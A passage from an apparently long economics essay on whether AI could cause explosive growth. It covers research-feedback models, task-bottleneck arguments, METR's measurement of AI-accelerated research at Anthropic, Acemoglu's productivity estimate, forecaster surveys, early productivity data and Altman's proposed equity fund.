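S is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate work or wait for each other. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if better tools make the next idea easier to find, and negative if researchers find the easy ideas first, which leaves harder ones.

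Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × A^(φ−1) × S^λ. With a fixed number of human researchers and φ below 1, the growth rate falls as technology advances. If AI does the research, so that better technology supplies more researchers and S rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes a constant times A^(φ+λ−1). It then rises with A only if φ + λ is above 1.

The table shows how long it takes technology to double, and double again, if the first doubling takes ten years.

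| φ + λ | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 years | 20 years | 28 years | No end date |
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | No end date |
| 1.5 | 7.1 years | 5 years | 3.5 years | 34 years |

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ ÷ (1 − φ), which is above 1 exactly when φ + λ is. In steady conditions, the ratio equals the growth of technology divided by the growth of research effort. Trammell and Korinek collect these estimates:

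| Field | λ ÷ (1 − φ) |
|---|---|
| Whole economy | About 1/3 |
| Whole economy, allowing for a fall in researchers' average ability | About 3/5 |
| Computer chips | About 5 |
| AI software | Above 1 |

The correction for ability matters because a company can run many copies of its best model, while a growing research workforce has to recruit less gifted people. The figure for chips is based on a research workforce that grew a fifth as fast as chip efficiency, and it assumes that chipmakers gained nothing from progress in other industries. For software, the computing needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year, and the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than this efficiency.

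The software estimate matters most for AI, and it is probably too high. Experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that much of the measured progress in algorithms came from methods that help more as training runs get bigger. If so, some of the progress attributed to researchers in the ratio was actually due to more chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that researchers also need compute for experiments and data for training, and that a shortage of either may slow software progress however many AI researchers there are.

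At a ratio of one-third, automating research without automating production adds little to long-run growth. If the population grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 0.33% a year with human researchers and 0.5% with automated ones. The short-run effect could be much larger. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain. That is about as many researchers as the world has now, and this computing capacity has been doubling every ten months.

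The ratio also doesn't determine how quickly an explosion would happen. If λ is 1 and 1 − φ is 0.5, the ratio is 2, and it is also 2 if λ is 0.1 and 1 − φ is 0.05. Both cases satisfy the condition for an explosion, but a thousand times as many researchers would make progress 1,000 times faster in the first and only twice as fast in the second. If the first doubling takes ten years, the singularity comes after 34 years in the first case, where researchers work well in parallel, and after about 290 in the second, where they work badly in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this concern and notes that the conventional method infers an explosion from past growth rates alone.

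### Putting the loops together

Automated production and automated research reinforce each other, since more output funds more research and better technology raises output. Suppose that output is proportional to A × K^α and that the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(φ−1) × K^ξ, where A is technology, K is capital and ξ is the strength of capital in research. Growth then explodes if ξ ÷ (1 − α) is greater than 1 − φ. If φ = −2, which fits the one-third estimate, and ξ = 0.5, this ratio must exceed 3. It is 0.75 when capital's share α is one-third, 2.5 when α is 0.8, and 5 when α is 0.9. So growth can explode before machines do everything, even when ideas are hard to find. This result depends on an assumption about how tasks combine that critics reject.

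Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments and finds that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth, roughly ten times faster than now, once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. One objection they consider is that regulation could hold growth below that rate by limiting what companies may develop or deploy.

Many of these models take the arrival of powerful AI as given. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also models how it gets built. It has three connected parts:

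- A model of AI development, in which compute and better algorithms produce more capable AI.
- An automation model, in which more capable AI takes over more tasks.
- A growth model, in which automation raises output, and the economy chooses how much to invest again. Adjustment costs penalise building too fast.

Users of GATE's online version set the assumptions and any policy interventions, and the model calculates how investment, automation and growth change over time. They can use it to compare scenarios, but not to check whether their assumptions are right. For example, growth takes off later if a user assumes that full automation needs a thousand times more compute.

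*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors whose advances help one another. Better software can help chip designers, whose chips then help software researchers. Growth explodes in the model if this feedback, together with the extra research that higher output finances, overcomes diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the result if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough.

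The six-year figure depends on the strength of the loops, which is an input to the simulation that nobody has measured well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists two tasks as future work, estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration and measuring the returns to research when growth is unsteady, as it would be in an explosion.

### The bottleneck reply

In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as the latest stage of a long process in which machines take over one task after another. According to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), growth in this model can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but bottlenecks may hold it back before then.

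How much they hold it back depends on the elasticity of substitution, here a measure of how well plenty of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. Suppose production consists of two equally weighted groups of tasks, one done by AI and the other by people. X and Z are the amounts of each, and both start at 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, then:

output = 2 ÷ (1/X + 1/Z)

As X grows, 1/X shrinks towards zero and output approaches 2 × Z. At an elasticity of 1, output is √(X × Z), which rises without limit as X grows.

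| AI's work (X) | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 31.6 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No ceiling |

Most of the gain at the lower elasticity comes early. Ten times as much AI work raises output by 82%, and all further increases together add only another 18 percentage points. Spread over 20 years, this doubling of output would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, more than the US economy's long-run rate, but the extra growth would then end.

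Jones and Tonetti give a general formula for the ceiling. If AI can do an unlimited amount of the tasks that now account for a share s of costs, and σ is the elasticity, output rises by a factor of (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)). Software is about 2% of US GDP, so at an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2%. At the same elasticity, the gain from automating all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, is 50%. That gain falls to 19% at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, while at 0.75 output more than triples.

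*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a summary of Jones's work by the managing editor of the journal that published it, gives the same 19%, but for AI replacing half of all inputs. At an elasticity of 0.3, replacing half would give 35%.

### Why the last few tasks matter so much

The formula also explains why full automation differs so sharply from nearly full automation.

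| Share of tasks AI does without limit | Rise in output, elasticity 0.3 | Rise in output, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3-fold | 2-fold |
| 90% | 2.7-fold | 10-fold |
| 95% | 3.6-fold | 20-fold |
| 99% | 7.2-fold | 100-fold |
| 100% | No ceiling | No ceiling |

If people still do even 1% of the work, growth slows to the rate at which they get better at their tasks once output from all the other tasks is abundant. Jones and Tonetti assume this rate is 0.5% a year. When machines can do the last task too, the formula has no scarce input left, and doubling the machines once again doubles output.

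This disagreement explains Erdil and Besiroglu's phrase "a majority or all" tasks. Automating a majority of tasks can be enough for explosive growth if the elasticity is 1 or more, but all tasks must be automated if it is 0.3.

There is some good historical evidence for the bottleneck view. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet its user isn't 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Productivity growth has also come mostly from giving machines new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the US business sector would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (TFP) up to 2023 if the set of automated tasks had frozen in 1950 while machines kept improving at those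 tasks.

That evidence comes from a period when machines always left people with plenty to do, so it is a much weaker guide to AI that can also choose the matrix. Jones and Tonetti suggest some tasks that people will probably keep for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. Only some of these look safe from a capable robot, but the model requires only that a few tasks stay with people.

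### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti run two simulations of future growth with automation in the production of both goods and ideas. In the first, machines across the economy keep improving at their historical pace. Growth rises slowly from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, every industry improves as fast as the computer industry has. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This simulation starts with 4.2% growth in 2020, twice the historical rate, so it overstates growth even before the forecast begins.

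Growth explodes in this model if a single measure of feedback strength is above 1. The measure is 2.06 in the computer version and 0.95, just below the threshold, in the cautious version. If the population grows by 1% a year, a value of 0.95 implies that growth eventually settles at 19% a year, though it takes far more than a century to get near that rate. A value of 0.90 would imply 9%.

The inputs aren't precise enough for such small differences. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, and they call this measurement "heroic". Based on those estimates, machines in the business sector have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that lower limit falls to 0.1 points. Jones and Tonetti also warn that the numbers in their March 2026 draft may change.

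Critics mostly accept the logic of weak links but dispute the predicted speed. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor cites a later account of the work, in which the fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040, but expects at least 30% because automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the disagreement between the two groups largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. The critics have a point about the computer scenario, which extrapolates from machines that needed a person to set up each new task, whereas a general AI agent might take over many tasks at once. Manual work would still remain unless robotics improves as quickly.

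### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Outsiders can now begin to observe the research loop that these models describe. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to unreleased AI models' scores, data on compute and interviews with staff. Its November assessment found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's overall range, which allows for more kinds of error, was 1.3 to 3.

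METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. On the central figures, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. People were still in charge of the research, and CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that the models couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important stages of training.

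Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. The two figures can still both be roughly right, because AI research has its own bottlenecks. If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

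Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models, all of which imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree with him, and he assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs than people do.

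METR's own estimate may be too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Unreleased models also affect the estimate a great deal. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change in pace.

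Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. METR reported seeing no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times about possible obstacles and wasn't confident in that conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

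A doubling of the pace is good evidence that AI has become a real input to AI research, but it doesn't establish that φ + λ is above 1. That would require each improvement in the models to speed up research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next improvement. METR found AI's contribution growing over time, which would happen early in an explosion, but also during a one-off gain while staff were still learning to use the tools. Theories of a software explosion describe the loop running on a fixed stock of chips, which nobody has observed because Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year.

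### From faster research to GDP

If AI research runs twice as fast, the economy doesn't necessarily grow faster, because a bottleneck elsewhere limits the total gain as well as the speed. For example, one estimate is that unlimited software would raise GDP by 2%. If that gain arrived over four years, it would add half a percentage point to annual growth. If research went twice as fast, it would add a full point for two years. Either way, the extra growth would then stop, with GDP 2% higher.

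Better models also have to reach people who can use them. A model that solves well-specified problems twice as well doesn't halve the time a hospital needs to test a drug or a city needs to approve a power line. Trammell and Korinek add that some knowledge may come only from doing things in the real economy. Today's models learned from text on the internet, and the next large gains may require data on what workers learn in their jobs. In that case, even a huge number of AIs as capable as Einstein would have to wait for the economy to produce that data.

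Weaker profit incentives could also limit growth. A company pays for research because it can earn money from an invention until a better one replaces it. If automated research makes every invention obsolete within weeks, companies earn less from each one and invest less in research. In one model that Trammell and Korinek discuss, partly automating research lowers growth for this reason.

Some benefits of AI barely appear in GDP. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude and Alpöge completed in November 2026 was a landmark in mathematics but added almost nothing to measured output. Conversable Economist suggests that gains in health could matter more to people than any effect of AI on growth.

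But Trammell and Korinek point out that faster research can also bring full automation closer. They argue that a burst of progress from automated research would fade if production still depended on people, though it could become permanent if it lasted long enough to produce machines that do all the remaining work. A doubling of progress in robotics would probably matter more for GDP than the doubling METR measured on Anthropic's benchmarks.

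Korinek and Charles Jones, who tend to stress opposite sides of this argument, have since worked on a model together. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, covers modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for the years to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. Other experts are just as divided. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that they disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, much less about how soon it will arrive.

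## Daron Acemoglu's small estimate and the 2026 survey of forecasters

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by a total of about 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07% a year. He released a first version in 2024, and other economists have since used the same formula to reach a figure ten times as high.

### Hulten's theorem and the four inputs

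Acemoglu starts from a 1978 result by the economist Charles Hulten. Under Hulten's theorem, when one activity gets cheaper, the whole economy's total factor productivity (TFP) rises by that activity's share of GDP times the percentage saved. Suppose a country spends $5 of every $100 on bookkeeping, and new software cuts the cost by 10%. The country saves 50 cents in every $100, so its TFP rises by 0.5%. The theorem is exact only for small changes. After a large one, people spend differently, and the bottlenecks in the growth models start to matter.

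To apply the theorem to AI, Acemoglu needs to know how much work AI will take over and how much it will save. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists his inputs:

TFP gain = tasks AI can affect × share worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs

0.66% = 20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5%

The first two numbers multiply to 4.6%, which is the "5% of tasks" that Acemoglu often mentions. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of those tasks. Labour is 53.5% of their total cost, so AI saves 14.4% of the total, and 14.4% of 4.6% is 0.66%.

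GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity makes extra investment worthwhile. If capital eventually grows as fast as output, GDP rises by 0.66% ÷ 0.535, or about 1.2%. Acemoglu's own range is 1% to 1.5%.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports a slightly lower TFP figure of 0.55%. The figure is lower because most experiments test easy, well-defined tasks, and Acemoglu expects AI to save less on hard ones. According to Inc. Russia, he gives the example of speech-recognition software, which he has used since 1997. Even with a version advertised as 99% accurate, he has to reread every message because the last 1% can change the meaning.

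### Which inputs have aged

Three of the four inputs describe the AI of 2022 to 2024. The 20% comes from a study of which tasks GPT-4 could speed up. The 23% comes from computer-vision research that compared the cost of an image-recognition system with the wages it would save. The 27% is an average from early experiments with call-centre staff and professional writers. This table changes only one or two of the inputs.

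| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| AI saves 45% of labour costs | 1.1% |
| Half of the exposed tasks are worth automating | 1.4% |
| All of the exposed tasks are worth automating | 2.9% |
| AI can affect 60% of tasks | 2.0% |
| AI can affect 60% of tasks, and half are worth automating | 4.3% |

Lower AI prices affect the estimate mainly by increasing the share of tasks worth automating. On their own, they could raise the estimate to 2.9% at most, because cheaper tokens don't let a model do new tasks or save more of a worker's time. Even 2.9% would be hard to reach this way. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, points out that a company also pays a fixed cost to fit AI into its own systems, and that this cost can't be observed directly. If it makes up most of the total cost, a project that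 wasn't worth doing in 2024 may still not be worth doing when tokens are almost free.

Acemoglu has kept his forecast. In an essay from autumn 2026, he conceded that models had improved faster than he expected, but he still saw few applications that were easy for companies to adopt and changed how they produce things. Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* quotes him calling the figure "no more than a guesstimate". That seems right, because changing one input changes the figure a lot.

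The forecast also covers less than people on both sides tend to assume. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that really large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", which he doesn't think is near. His 0.66% is therefore a forecast for a decade without AGI, and someone who expects AGI by 2030 could accept all of his arithmetic. The forecast also leaves out gains from faster research and from new tasks that nobody could do before. Acemoglu thinks new tasks are the better route to large gains, but that companies are focusing mostly on automation.

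### Larger estimates from similar formulas

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put higher numbers into Acemoglu's formula in 2024. MIT Stone Center's comparison shows where the gap comes from.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
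| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

The largest difference is in how many tasks AI can affect. According to Karger and colleagues, Aghion and Bunel rely on estimates of what GPT-4 could do with extra software built around it. Now that agents can search files and run programs, their estimate is probably closer to the truth than 20%. The 50% figure is harder to defend because it depends on what companies find profitable, and there is little evidence on that yet. Aghion and Bunel also expect the gain to fade unless AI automates research.

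The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, or roughly 2.5% to 6% over a decade. Its economists assume wider adoption than Acemoglu does. They also model each industry separately, which lets them include a drag on growth that his formula leaves out. When AI makes some industries much more productive, their prices fall and they become a smaller part of the economy, so industries with slower productivity growth count for more.

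The OECD's higher range, 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year, is for labour productivity in the countries most exposed to AI. Labour productivity is output per hour of work, and it also rises when workers get more equipment. Dividing the TFP range by a labour share of 0.6 gives 0.4 to 1.0, so much of the gap between the two ranges comes from using different measures of productivity.

In the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, Korinek, Jones and their co-authors apply a similar formula over the six years to 2030. The GDP and unemployment figures come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

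| Scenario | Share of tasks using AI | TFP gain | GDP gain by 2030 | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 0.7% | 1.6% | Little change |
| Substantial | 12% | 3.1% | 8.3% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 13.4% | 32% | Nearly 12% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast, with about the same share of tasks and the same saving on each, but over six years instead of ten. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all tasks and cuts the cost of each by about 55%. So an AI company's economists and one of the industry's best-known sceptics overlap at the low end, but differ in how seriously they take the high end.

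### What better models did for consultants and managers

Acemoglu holds the saving per task fixed at 27%, although models keep improving. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, tried to measure the improvement in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025). Merali had over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do tasks from their own professions, which took about 26 minutes each. Some worked without AI, and the others had one of 13 language models, assigned at random. Participants earned $15 for each acceptable task, or $30 if an experienced person in the same field rated it at least 5 out of 7.

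With AI, people earned 81% more base pay per minute because they worked faster, and their average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. Merali attributes 56% of this to larger training runs and the rest to better methods. That split is very uncertain, because chance alone would produce a compute effect that large about 31% of the time.

The gains were concentrated in analysis and writing, where AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute. Merali also set "agentic" tasks, which involve several steps in other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The gain on these tasks was 34 cents a minute (p = 0.46) and the yearly improvement was about 5%, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

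The participants used chatbots that took in and produced text, with hardly any access to tools, so the participants had to operate the spreadsheet themselves. The result is good evidence that a chatbot is a poor assistant for multi-step office work. It doesn't show that AI agents are useless for such work, because the experiment didn't test an agent that could open the spreadsheet.

The results on quality may matter more. Merali also had the models do the analytical tasks alone, and the best of them scored above 6 out of 7. People working with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, so those with the best models handed in worse work than the model would have produced alone. Merali suggests that people can improve a draft only if it isn't much better than what they could write. If this is common, companies will get little extra quality from a better model until they let it complete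 the work without a person editing it. But these were short tasks with nothing at stake, and in a real job the person also catches mistakes that would be expensive later.

Merali then puts these results into Acemoglu's formula and projects a 20% rise in US productivity over ten years. This is too high because he uses the wrong number in the formula. He multiplies by 175%, the increase in hourly output he expects from workers using AI on exposed tasks by the middle of the decade. The formula uses the percentage fall in cost. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour costs 64% less per unit, so the correct product is 19.9% × 64% × 57%, or about 7%. Even if AI did every exposed task at no cost, the formula would give only 11%.

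Because AI costs so little compared with professional wages, he also leaves out the share of tasks worth automating. Restoring Acemoglu's 23% for that share gives a gain of 1.7%, and using Aghion and Bunel's 50% instead gives 3.6%.

### The survey of economists and forecasters

From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent forecasting records, and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave an overall forecast and then separate ones for three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030.

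| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated labs make fast progress on solar cells | Years of research take months or days |
| Freelance software jobs | Half of those that take a person a day | Almost all of those that take five days | Better than every freelancer |
| Robots | Can unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Can help in any home or factory |
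| Economists' probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are today. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents had to judge how quickly people would use it.

The median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year, higher than the 2% or so that government and private forecasters typically expect in the medium run and the 1.7% they expect in the long run. If the rapid scenario came true, the median economist would expect growth of 3.5% a year by 2050. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% to 55%, and AI would account for about half of that drop, or ten million jobs.

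Karger and colleagues calculate that 3.5% growth would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than 2.5% growth would. That is a large gain, but the US has grown at that rate for a decade before, most recently in 1992–2001. Economists' 80% range for growth in 2050 under rapid AI progress is 1% to 7%. Such a range normally leaves a 10% chance on each side, so they give growth above 7% about a 10% chance. Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, put the chance of explosive growth, which starts at 30%, at roughly half by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

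The economists' written reasons were mostly about delay and scarcity. Earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity, power plants and factories take years to build, and some work will still need people. They also mentioned ageing populations and trade wars. Several doubted that any rich country could sustain growth above 10%, since none has. That argument is weak for the rapid scenario, because no rich country has had machines that surpass people at most tasks. The argument that some work will still need people is stronger, because the scenario covers most tasks but not all.

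### What the experts disagree about

An overall forecast depends on how likely someone thinks each scenario is and what they expect to happen in it. Karger and colleagues split the differences between experts' forecasts into these two parts. Suppose, for example, that everyone expects 2% growth unless progress is rapid.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if it happens | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
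| Ana | 10% | 4% | 2.2% |
| Ben | 40% | 4% | 2.8% |
| Carla | 25% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| David | 25% | 8% | 3.5% |

Ana and Ben disagree about AI, while Carla and David disagree about economics. The real experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes was mostly like Carla and David's. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that the pace of AI progress was the main source of disagreement. If the survey is right, news of a better model shouldn't resolve much of the disagreement, because Carla would still expect 2.4%.

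The method probably overstates this result for the 2050 forecasts. The scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not over the next 20 years. Two people who agree about 2030 may expect very different AI in 2050, and the calculation counts that difference as a disagreement about economics.

AI in late 2026 doesn't fit any one scenario. In mathematics it is far past the slow scenario, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed in November. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper written before that proof, cites OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, as a sign that AI is speeding up research. In software, Soto and colleagues wrote in July that AI could handle tasks that take a full working week within years if the trend in METR's time horizon continued. The moderate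 scenario also uses five-day jobs as its standard, but it requires AI to do almost all of them as reliably as a human, while METR's measure requires success only half the time.

AI is further behind in physical work. Acemoglu expects manufacturing and construction to take longer because robots are limited and so is AI's understanding of space and causation. If the economists answered the survey again today, they would probably give the slow scenario less than a 39% chance, but the survey's definition of rapid progress still requires capable robots in every kind of home and factory.

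### What the statistics can show so early

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone, it rose at an annual rate of 3.6%. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

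AI explains little of that improvement. Carollo and colleagues find that most of it began before generative AI spread, and that growth over the latest year was no faster than the average since 2019. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that a few industries account for most of the gains since late 2022. Industries that use more AI grew faster, but adoption explains little of the overall shift. Soto and colleagues add that productivity has long grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI, so their recent lead may not be due to AI.

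The economist Alex Imas is more hopeful. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, from March 2026, he sees signs of AI in revised national data. He also explains why gains on single tasks are slow to add up. A programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for reviews and go to meetings.

AI has had a clearer effect on GDP through investment. Soto and colleagues estimate that spending on software, data centres and computing equipment added meaningfully to US growth from 2025 to early 2026, though imports of that equipment offset much of the effect in some quarters. This spending counts towards GDP when companies build the data centres, whether or not the AI later raises productivity.

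Estimates of AI adoption vary by survey. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the Census Bureau found about 18% of US firms using AI at the end of 2025, and Fortune reported in December 2026 that the share had reached a quarter. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, in which 69% of businesses were using AI. The Census survey asks about the past two weeks and includes many small firms, which use AI less.

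Most of this use is light. *High hopes*, an investment newsletter, reports that people in the same four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. At the speed-up Merali measured, that would save about 1.2 hours, or 3% of a 40-hour week. But the executives reported a productivity gain of only 0.3% over three years. Some of the saved time is probably lost to the waiting and meetings that Imas describes, and Merali's tasks may have suited AI unusually well.

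There is even less good evidence on profits. An MIT report that 95% of businesses had earned nothing from AI made headlines in 2025, but it relied on a few dozen interviews and a small survey. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical US firms and found that measured gains were smaller than executives thought. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than lower costs. National statistics can miss this kind of benefit, for example when a company improves its service without raising the price.

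Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Robert Solow, who said in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere "but in the productivity statistics". Acemoglu makes a similar point about electricity, which had reached only half of factories and homes by the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations. Companies also spend time and money reorganising before they benefit from a new technology, and statistics record this spending long before the gains. Both a sceptic and a patient optimist would therefore expect a weak result in 2026.

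We can't yet use national data to distinguish between most of these forecasts. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised productivity growth for the second quarter from 1.4% to 2.1%, a change ten times as large as the yearly effect Acemoglu estimates and about equal to Aghion and Bunel's estimate. The extreme Anthropic Institute scenario, which averages 2.1 points of extra TFP growth a year, is an exception. If AI were already adding that much, everything else in the economy would have contributed almost nothing to the past year's growth, which is hard to believe.

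An answer may come sooner from company surveys. The executives in the four-country survey expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, but at Acemoglu's rate, it would rise by only 0.2%.

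## Promises of abundance and who would receive it

Growth forecasts estimate how much an economy will produce, but not who will receive it. Altman and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, both expect AI to bring enough wealth for everyone. Only Altman has estimated what people might get, and his most detailed figures date from 2021.

### Altman's national fund

Altman (2021), in *Moore's Law for Everything*, predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero and that the price of goods would follow. He asked readers to imagine decades in which everything, from housing to food, halves in price every two years. But he thought most people would be worse off unless governments changed their policies, because power would shift from workers to the owners of capital.

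He therefore proposed an American Equity Fund. Every year, large companies would give it new shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land. All American adults would receive a yearly payment in cash and shares. Altman estimated its size ten years ahead from these assumptions:

| | Companies | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Value in 2021 | $50 trillion | $30 trillion |
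| After doubling in ten years | $100 trillion | $60 trillion |
| After a 15% drop caused by the tax | $85 trillion | $51 trillion |
| Yearly tax at 2.5% | $2.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| Payment to each of 250 million adults | $8,500 | $5,100 |

The total is $13,600, which Altman gives as about $13,500. It assumes a doubling in a decade, which takes growth of only about 7% a year, not explosive growth. But more than a third of the money comes from land, which Altman expected to appreciate faster than in the past because its supply is fixed. That is hard to reconcile with housing that halves in price every two years. His own example of cheap housing leaves out the price of land, since robots build the house "on land you already own".

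Altman has since moved away from basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes him preferring "universal basic wealth", an ownership share in what AI creates. In May 2026 he said that fixed cash payments alone wouldn't be enough, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026). In June, Altman and Pachocki promised everyone on Earth "a personal AGI" and the chance of a "meaningful share" in the prosperity, but didn't name an amount (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026). Altman had said in March that he doesn't "think anyone knows what to do" about the balance between labour and capital, according to Fortune.

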